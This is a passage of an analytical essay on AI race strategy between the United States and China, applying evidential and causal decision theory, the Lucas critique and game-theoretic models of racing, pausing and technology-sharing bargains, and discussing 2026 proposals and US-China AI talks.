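| | Short lead | Long lead |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 60% |
| Pace | 25% | 55% |

Racing is 5 points better in both columns, perhaps because the leader gets useful AI, such as better cyber defenses, sooner. A long lead adds 30 points under either strategy. The next table shows how the overall chance of a good outcome depends on each strategy's effect on the lead.

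| Chance of a long lead if the leader races | Chance of a long lead if it paces | Good outcome if it races | Good outcome if it paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 30% | 70% | 39% | 46% |
| 60% | 20% | 48% | 31% |

If the strategy doesn't affect the lead, racing keeps its 5-point advantage. If pacing makes a long lead much more likely, pacing is better by 46 percent to 39. This could happen if racing provoked the rival and left the leader no time to improve its security. If racing makes a long lead more likely, because slowing down lets the follower catch up, racing is better by 48 percent to 31.

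Treating the lead as fixed therefore leads to the wrong choice only when pacing lengthens the lead. When racing lengthens it, the government still makes the right choice but underestimates how much is at stake. Someone who believes that pacing is safer at any given lead could make the opposite mistake. Suppose the chances in the two columns were 30 and 60 percent for pacing, and 25 and 55 percent for racing. A planner who ignored the effect on the lead would choose to pace. But if racing raised the chance of a long lead from 20 to 60 percent, racing would be better, by 43 percent to 36.

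To choose a strategy, a planner therefore needs to know whether it would increase or reduce the lead, not just that it would have an effect. The evidence on how rivals react is too limited to settle this for every leader and policy.

### When pacing is only a sign of a long lead

Jeffrey's method uses the probability of each state given the act, whether or not the act causes the state. Jeffrey later acknowledged in *Decision* that causal influence played no part in his 1965 book. Philosophers call his method evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only the effects an act would cause.

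The two theories agree on the race-or-pace example if pacing lengthens the lead. They can disagree if pacing is only a sign of a long lead. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In Jeffrey's version of the example, people with the gene have a 20 percent chance of cancer and people without it have a 1 percent chance, whether or not they smoke. People with the gene are more likely to smoke, so the risk is 9.3 percent among smokers who continue and 2.5 percent among those who quit. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer.

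The same could happen with AI. Suppose leaders who will have a long lead anyway feel safe enough to pace, while leaders who will have a short one race. A study of many such leaders might find that 70 percent of those who paced had a long lead, compared with 30 percent of those who raced. A simple evidential calculation with these figures would recommend pacing, by 46 percent to 39. Causal decision theory would use the same chance of a long lead for both strategies. If that chance were 50 percent, it would recommend racing, by 45 percent to 40.

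This disagreement shrinks when the leader knows its own position well. Jeffrey found that a smoker who was sure which gene he had would prefer to keep smoking whichever gene it was, because quitting would tell him nothing new. Likewise, a government that already knows why its lead will be long learns nothing more about the lead by deciding to pace. The greater danger is that outside analysts will see leaders with long leads slowing down and conclude that slowing down made the leads long.

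Evidential and causal decision theory can also disagree when two rivals think alike but cannot communicate. If one secretly decides to hold back, that is evidence that the other will too, but it does not cause the other to hold back. Evidential decision theory may then recommend holding back, while causal decision theory recommends racing. AI developers can see each other's released models and, to some extent, their data centers, so most of the influence between them is causal. The dispute therefore matters mainly for decisions that a rival could not discover in time to respond.

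### Advice that undermines or confirms itself

Suppose a strategy map recommends racing if the lead will probably be short and pacing if it will probably be long. In the race-or-pace example, this map fails in two ways, depending on how the strategy affects the lead.

If racing makes a long lead more likely, following the map's advice changes the odds on which that advice was based. A government that plans to race has a 60 percent chance of a long lead, so according to the map it should pace. Once it plans to pace, that chance falls to 20 percent, and according to the map it should race. The government therefore can't settle on either strategy while following the map.

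If pacing makes a long lead more likely, the map can support whichever strategy a government already plans to follow. A government that plans to race has only a 30 percent chance of a long lead, so the map shows racing as the better choice. One that plans to pace has a 70 percent chance, so the map shows pacing as the better choice. Both governments appear to be right, but the one that paces has a 46 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with only 39 percent for the one that races.

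The running example from the earlier sections shows how self-undermining advice might work out. The leader gains 2 points a month and has a catch-up time of 11 months. Following its map, it pauses whenever the catch-up time is more than nine months and races otherwise. After two months of pausing, the catch-up time is down to nine months and the leader has to race again. Once it has regained a little ground, it pauses again. On average it gains about 1.5 points a month, the speed that keeps the catch-up time near nine months. A planner who had expected a long pause would instead get a slowdown of about a quarter.

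Using up a lead may be a sensible policy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader deliberately gives up its whole lead for safety. The mistake is to make a plan that works only if the leader still has its lead after using it up.

Self-confirming advice is harder to notice. Suppose the same leader decides that 11 months is too short and doubles its speed, but the follower doubles its own research and the catch-up time returns to 11 months. At the next review, officials get the same advice from the map, to race, although both countries are now approaching dangerous AI faster. They may even conclude that racing was essential because they would have fallen behind without it.

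A leader that follows self-undermining advice soon sees its lead shrink and can reconsider, but one that follows self-confirming advice sees only the results it expected and would have to try something else to find out whether it was wrong. A brief trial might not be enough, because the gap in the running example takes five and a half months to move halfway to its new level.

### Patterns that change when policy changes

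Economists know a similar problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a model can be good at short-term forecasting but useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. People change their behavior when policy changes, so relationships that held under the old policy may stop holding.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. If a government accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment permanently, firms and workers would come to expect the higher inflation and allow for it when they set prices and wages, and the pattern could break down.

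The average seven-month lag of Chinese AI models since 2023 is useful for forecasting while policies stay roughly the same, but it could badly mislead a planner considering a long pause.

In the running example, the lag is seven months when the leader gains 4 points a month and six months when it gains 2, but it shrinks to zero when the leader gains half a point a month. An analyst who had seen only the two faster speeds might draw a straight line through them and wrongly predict a lag of just over five months at the slowest.

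The analyst is wrong here even though the follower has not changed its behavior. An analyst who separated the follower's own research from what it learns by diffusion would get the right answer. But Lucas's objection applies to those quantities too, because the follower might do more or less research after seeing the leader slow down. In the running example, that reaction alone could change the catch-up time from 11 months to anywhere between seven and 16.

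Security policy has the same problem. Fort Knox still needs guards even though nobody has ever robbed it, because the guards are the reason thieves stay away. Similarly, Anthropic reported no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview, but it offered the model only to selected partners. People might try to copy the model if Anthropic sold it to everyone.

Planners can use the Lucas critique to identify which evidence to distrust, but not to predict what will happen instead. The critique also applies more strongly to larger changes in policy. A two-week delay is unlikely to change how the follower behaves, so the historical pattern is still a fair guide to the delay's effects. For a year-long pause or a complete ban on chips, planners need a theory of how the follower would respond.

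### Should a country race whatever its rival does?

A common argument for racing takes the rival's choice as given. If the rival holds back, a country can win by racing. If the rival races, the country has to race to avoid losing, so racing seems better either way.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument as a table of payoffs and then revise it in three steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. The next table gives one country's payoffs at each step. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back in return before holding back is the country's better choice, assuming the rival will certainly race if the country does.

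| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

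Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their payoffs only as a ranking of the outcomes, so the percentages are illustrative. In the top row, racing gives the country a payoff of 2, because the rival races too. Holding back gives it 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if not. So although racing dominates in this row, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow.

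The first revision is based on several independent dangers, including AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a rival afraid of losing. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first danger. The second revision is based on doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate, since the loser might steal the winner's model or sabotage its work. The third adds the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

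After these changes, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, as with Jervis's stag hunters. In every row, a country that is certain its rival will race gets a higher payoff by racing, so the revisions do not refute the argument for racing against a rival that will race whatever happens.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that holding back makes a country's rival substantially less likely to race. Racing may convince the rival that it must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can also use deterrence and agreements to influence its rival. Treating a race as inevitable could therefore cause one.

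They add that there was no race to AGI when they wrote in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. That argument is weaker by late 2026, after new chip restrictions and a public dispute over distillation, although Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best models. The claim that American restraint would make China less likely to race is plausible but largely untested, because the United States has not tried it. Even without trust, a follower that relies on copying has to slow down when the leader does.

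The argument also depends on whether a race would be worse than losing. In the table, a country gets 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If racing carried a high enough risk of human extinction, that order could be reversed, and a country should then hold back even if its rival was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this question open. Someone who believes a race would probably cause extinction, but that people could survive domination by a rival, has much less need to know how the rival will respond.

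### How weak must the effect be?

A defender of strategy maps can reply that strategy affects the lead too little to matter. In the race-or-pace example, racing has a 5-point advantage at any given lead and a long lead is worth 30 points, so pacing is better only if it raises the chance of a long lead by more than 5/30, or about 17 percentage points. If it raised that chance only from 40 to 50 percent, racing would still be better, by 42 percent to 40, and treating the lead as fixed would do no harm.

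The threshold can also be expressed in months. A long lead adds six months to the catch-up time, so raising its probability by 17 percentage points adds one month on average. The next table shows how the threshold grows with the advantage of racing.

| Advantage of racing at a given lead | Rise in the chance of a long lead that pacing needs | Average gain in catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 points | 0.4 months |
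| 5 points | 17 points | 1 month |
| 10 points | 33 points | 2 months |
| 20 points | 67 points | 4 months |
| 30 points or more | Impossible | – |

Racing avoids this objection only if its worst outcome is at least as good as pacing's best outcome. That condition is much stronger than being better in each column, and it seems unlikely to hold for such an uncertain choice.

The earlier sections suggest that strategy can change the catch-up time by well over a month. In the running example, halving diffusion eventually adds 11 months, while halving the leader's speed removes more than five months if the follower does not react. Effects this large could change the decision in most rows of the table. But pacing helps the leader only if it raises the chance of better security or a slower rival enough to outweigh the lost lead time.

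The threshold also depends on how much a longer lead improves safety. In the example, each extra month of catch-up time is worth 5 points. Gan's simulations give a similar value if the danger ends when the first country finishes. Three more months of pausing, together with the slower diffusion that allowed them, reduced the risk of catastrophe by 11 points, or nearly 4 points a month. If the danger continued until both countries finished, a year's pause reduced the risk by only 5 points. Pacing would then need to add about a year to the catch-up time to offset a 5-point disadvantage, so a planner who expected that kind of danger could reasonably treat the lead as fixed.

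A single company has less influence than a government over the lead between countries, but it can ignore that influence only if it is small compared with the other effects of its choice. Suppose one company's pacing raised the chance of a long American lead by only 4 percentage points, which adds 1.2 points in the example. If pacing also directly subtracted only 1 point, because other American companies continued as before, it would still be better to pace.

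## How can one plan for a lead that the plan will change?

A planner can't know whether the lead will be long or short without knowing what the leader will do. But the planner can estimate what the lead would be if the leader raced or paced. A response pattern describes both cases.

### Response patterns

The leader can race or pace, and either strategy can produce a long or short lead, which gives four response patterns. The follower may be so short of chips that the lead will be long whatever the leader does, or so good at its own research that the lead will be short either way. The lead may be long only if the leader races, because pacing would let the follower catch up. Or it may be long only if the leader paces, because racing would provoke the follower and leave no time to improve security.

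The philosopher David Lewis set out this approach in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He called the response patterns dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things a decision-maker cares about depend on his actions. The leader's choice can't determine which pattern holds, since every pattern already includes the result of each choice. Response patterns, unlike the size of the lead, can therefore serve as Savage's states of the world.

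The next table gives each pattern an invented probability and takes the chances of a good outcome from the race-or-pace table.

| Response pattern | Probability | Good outcome if the leader races | Good outcome if it paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long either way | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| Short either way | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Long only if the leader races | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Long only if the leader paces | 50% | 30% | 55% |
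| Weighted average | – | 39% | 46% |

With these probabilities, racing leads to a long lead 30 percent of the time, and pacing does so 70 percent of the time. The averages therefore match the 39 and 46 percent that Jeffrey's method gave.

Racing no longer dominates, because it is 25 points worse than pacing if the lead will be long only when the leader paces. Pacing is the better choice when that pattern is more than 17 percentage points likelier than its opposite, in which the lead will be long only if the leader races. Here it is 40 percentage points likelier. That assumption is optimistic about pacing, because slowing down shortens the lead unless it also brings much better security or a slower rival. If a government considered the two patterns equally likely, racing would be 5 points better.

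The table also shows that intelligence on how a rival would respond can be worth more than a better estimate of how far behind it is. If the lead were fixed, learning its size would not help in this example, because racing is better at both sizes. A government that learned the true response pattern before choosing would pace in one case and race in the other three, raising its average chance of a good outcome from 46 to 51.5 percent.

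### A rule that sets the lead

A real leader can change speed from month to month, so it needs a rule that covers every size of lead. One such rule is to slow down when the lead is above a threshold and race when it is below. The previous section described a leader that followed such a rule and was surprised when its long pause never came. The rule can work well if the leader chooses the threshold knowing what lead that threshold will produce.

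Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 point a month and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. The leader gains 2 points a month when it races and 1.2 when it slows down. By the resting-gap formula, the gap would settle at 10 points if the leader always raced and at 2 if it always slowed down. If the threshold is 6, the gap shrinks whenever it is above 6 and grows whenever it is below, so it settles at 6. If the threshold is 4, the gap settles at 4, even though the two countries' abilities are the same.

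The next table assumes that the leader starts 10 points ahead and that AI becomes dangerous once the leader has gained another 60.

| Leader's rule | Gap settles at | Leader's speed once settled | Time until AI is dangerous | Catch-up time then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 10 points | 2 points a month | 30 months | 6.9 months |
| Slow down above 6 points | 6 points | 1.6 points a month | 39 months | 4.7 months |
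| Slow down above 4 points | 4 points | 1.4 points a month | 45 months | 3.4 months |
| Always go slowly | 2 points | 1.2 points a month | 50 months | 1.9 months |

With a threshold of 4, the leader gains 15 months on the way to dangerous AI and gives up only three and a half months of catch-up time at the end. The leader loses so little because a narrow gap gives the follower less to copy, so the follower slows down too. Whether the leader should make this trade depends on when safety research is most useful. If a month of it near the end is worth five months now, as it might be if AI systems do most of the work, the leader should save its lead.

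A leader could instead advance at a steady 1.6 points a month, which would also produce a gap of 6. If the follower's own research turns out to add 1.3 points a month instead of 1, this leader's gap will fall to 3, while a leader with a threshold of 6 will keep its 6 points by racing most of the time. But the threshold rule requires an accurate measure of the gap. If the leader believes the gap is 2 points wider than it is, perhaps because the follower is withholding its best model, the true gap will settle at 4. A follower that knows the rule therefore has a reason to appear further behind than it is.

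A good rule must also account for danger. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader's speed depends both on the gap and on how far its AI is above the level that safety research can handle. If the risk grows gradually above that level, a leader slightly over it may do best to race a little further before it stops and waits. Firms that care more about the distant future find pacing easier to sustain, because they give more weight to the higher risks later in a race. But the rule that is best for the firms is not always safe, because in some cases both do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

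### What recent models hold fixed

Models of AI races differ in how much of the lead depends on the actors' choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines an advantage that one country has from the start with a further boost for a country that races while its rival pauses.

| Model | What is fixed | What the actors choose | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
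| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's capability | Level of safety, once | The leader gives it up for safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's capability | Level of safety, once | Safety choices and luck can outweigh it |
| Stafford and colleagues | Rate of learning | When to use the technology, and how powerful a version | It changes by luck |
| Roussel and colleagues | Capability gap, size of the boost | Race or pause, once | Racing adds the boost |
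| Gan | Follower's own research, rate of diffusion | Leader's speed, joint pauses | It follows from the leader's speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Top speed, progress of safety research | Each firm's speed at every moment | It follows from both firms' speeds |

The last two models come closest to what a planner needs, but Gan's follower never reacts to the leader, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms never learn from each other. None of the six models combines copying with a follower that chooses how hard to work, so a planner still has to judge the probabilities of the response patterns without a model that covers them.

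Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence, and pausing to make it safe, which removes the risk but slows the state down. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the most hostile case, a safe defeat is worth 0. Loss of control harms both states equally, and the harm can be many times greater than the value of victory.

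Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.1. If both states make the same choice and are fairly sure what winning takes, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of advantage. So if the leader pauses while the follower races, the follower becomes the favorite, with a 62 percent chance of winning.

Their main result is that a mutual pause becomes stable once states believe losing control would be harmful enough. The next table applies their formulas to this hostile case, with harms given as multiples of the value of a safe victory.

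| Leader's advantage | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Where both outcomes are stable, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. When the states are level, either doubling the uncertainty about who would win or making victory 30 percent less valuable compared with defeat would lower the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to about 0.8.

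Although the paper treats the advantage as given, a government can use the table to compare the advantages it might aim for. If chip controls raised its advantage from 0 to 0.1, a mutual pause would become possible only once the cost reached 2.8, up from 1.6, because the follower would have less to lose by gambling. But distrust could no longer prevent a pause once the cost passed 4.3, down from 8.9, because the leader would then pause whatever the follower did. So a longer lead makes a pause harder to reach if governments are moderately worried, and easier if they are very worried.

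Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and a series of government actions from 2023 on. The evidence is stronger for the public than for governments, since Trump in 2025 rescinded one of those actions, President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. The model allows only one decision, and it ends when the first state succeeds. In a longer contest, a state that paused could see its rival racing and resume, which would make pausing less risky.

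### Trading technology for restraint

Two countries can also reach an agreement about the lead. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines when a leader can get a follower to show restraint in exchange for technology. In their model, two states build up AI knowledge through research, which sometimes causes accidents that harm both. A state reaches transformative AI at a level of knowledge that neither knows in advance. This breakthrough brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other state.

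Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same until the leader reaches transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing. If the deal holds, the leader is sure to finish first, the follower keeps gaining knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

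The bargain can fail if the gap is too small or too large. A follower that is close behind would rather try to win. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In one of the paper's examples, both sides accept when the gap is two discoveries, but the follower refuses when it is one and the leader refuses when it is three or more.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries come quickly, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, ordinary AI is moderately valuable and the stakes of the breakthrough are high. If ordinary AI is worth little, any wide enough gap will prevent a race, because a distant follower gives up or accepts a deal, but if it is worth too much, no gap will. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter in the same example,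 the leader never shares, because avoiding a race is no longer worth what it would have to give up.

The leader could offer money instead, and in some cases only money works. But a follower that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this and refuse at the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the follower can always threaten to race again. Some of these deals hold even if the leader can't tell whether the follower is doing research in secret, because that research costs money and an accident would expose it.

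Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, would not accept this without something in return, so the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

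It is unclear how much of this success the bargain explains. Security guarantees from allies also discouraged countries from building weapons, and one scholar whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Some studies even find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

AI fits the bargain less well than nuclear power does, because knowledge that makes one AI model more useful often helps to build a more powerful one, whereas a reactor and a bomb are different products. The deal also requires the follower to leave transformative AI to the leader for good, which China seems very unlikely to accept. China might accept a narrower deal, such as receiving American safety methods in return for inspected limits on training. The United States has reason to doubt that a longer lead always helps in negotiations, because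 a lead long enough to end the Chinese threat would also end the main American reason to offer China anything.

### Plan A and the talks of 2026

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

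In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the first steps are for each country to declare its compute and for the whole world to stop training new models for a time. Inspectors would probably check that data centers were only running existing models. AI later reaches the level of top human experts, and the countries pause at that level from 2035 to 2040. Gan writes that during this pause, inspectors count chips, training takes place only in data centers they have audited, and researchers work in the open. The summary gives two reasons against a permanent pause. It would probably collapse within years or decades, and a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed.

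The inspections should slow a cheater a lot. One reason Gan's response window shrinks quickly is that his cheating follower uses its entire research program, but a cheater under Plan A would have to hide its chips. In the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. By Gan's square-root rule, the secret project would move at about 7 percent of the speed that all the research chips could support. A five-year pause is therefore more plausible than his calculations suggest, provided inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

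In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes another safeguard, leaving data centers vulnerable on purpose so that each side can destroy the other's. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, but data centers could not survive one, so a government might seize or strike them first during a false alarm. Friedman prefers smaller steps, including crisis hotlines and shared tests for catastrophic abilities.

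A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets no restart date. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, limit the computation used in training runs and halt dangerous progress until it could continue safely.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls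 it AI. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

On November 10, before another meeting between the two leaders, planned for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

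None of these measures limits chips, training or speed, so they do not change the lead. Exchanging test methods resembles Stafford and Trager's bargain but requires no restraint. The incident channel may still be useful later, because any agreement to slow down would need a quick way to raise a suspected violation. Trump's remark suggests that he thinks guardrails would use up the American lead, although he did not mention that China might slow down too.

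### When a fixed lead is good enough

Planners can often ignore response patterns over a short period, because the gap has little time to change. If the leader in the running example halves its speed, its 12-point gap shrinks by less than 1 point in the first month but by more than 6 in a year. A company deciding whether to delay a release by two weeks can safely use today's lead, but a government planning for 2028 can't rely on it.

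Small actors can often treat the lead as fixed too. But each of three American companies could be right that it has little influence over the lead between countries, even though the three together largely determine that lead. Anyone writing a law or agreement that covers all three should therefore not treat the lead as fixed.

A planner can use a similar shortcut for the parts of the problem that respond slowly. China cannot build many new chip factories by 2028, so someone planning for that year can treat China's chipmaking as nearly fixed. But copying can speed up or slow down within months, so the planner should let it vary.

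Outside these cases, skeptics can object that response patterns are much harder to estimate than leads, because nobody has watched a leading country stop for a year. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly, and four strategies with three possible lead sizes each already give 81.

To compare the strategies, however, a planner needs only the probability of each lead size under each strategy. That takes eight numbers, rather than one for each of the 81 patterns. A planner who treats the lead as fixed is also making an estimate. They are assuming that the follower will not respond and that the leader's own speed makes no difference, which gives zero probability to every pattern in which strategy matters. The evidence does not support a figure as precise as zero. Using a rough guess instead may not change the decision, since racing remains the better choice in the race-or-pace example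 if the effect on the lead is small.

The skeptics are right that rough guesses are easy to abuse. Officials who want to race can say that pacing would not slow the rival, just as they can pick the estimate of the lead that suits them. This would be harder if, before choosing a strategy, they had to write down their probabilities and what evidence would change those probabilities. For example, a government that expects the November chip rule to slow Chinese developers could record how much longer it expects them to take between major releases, and check a year later.
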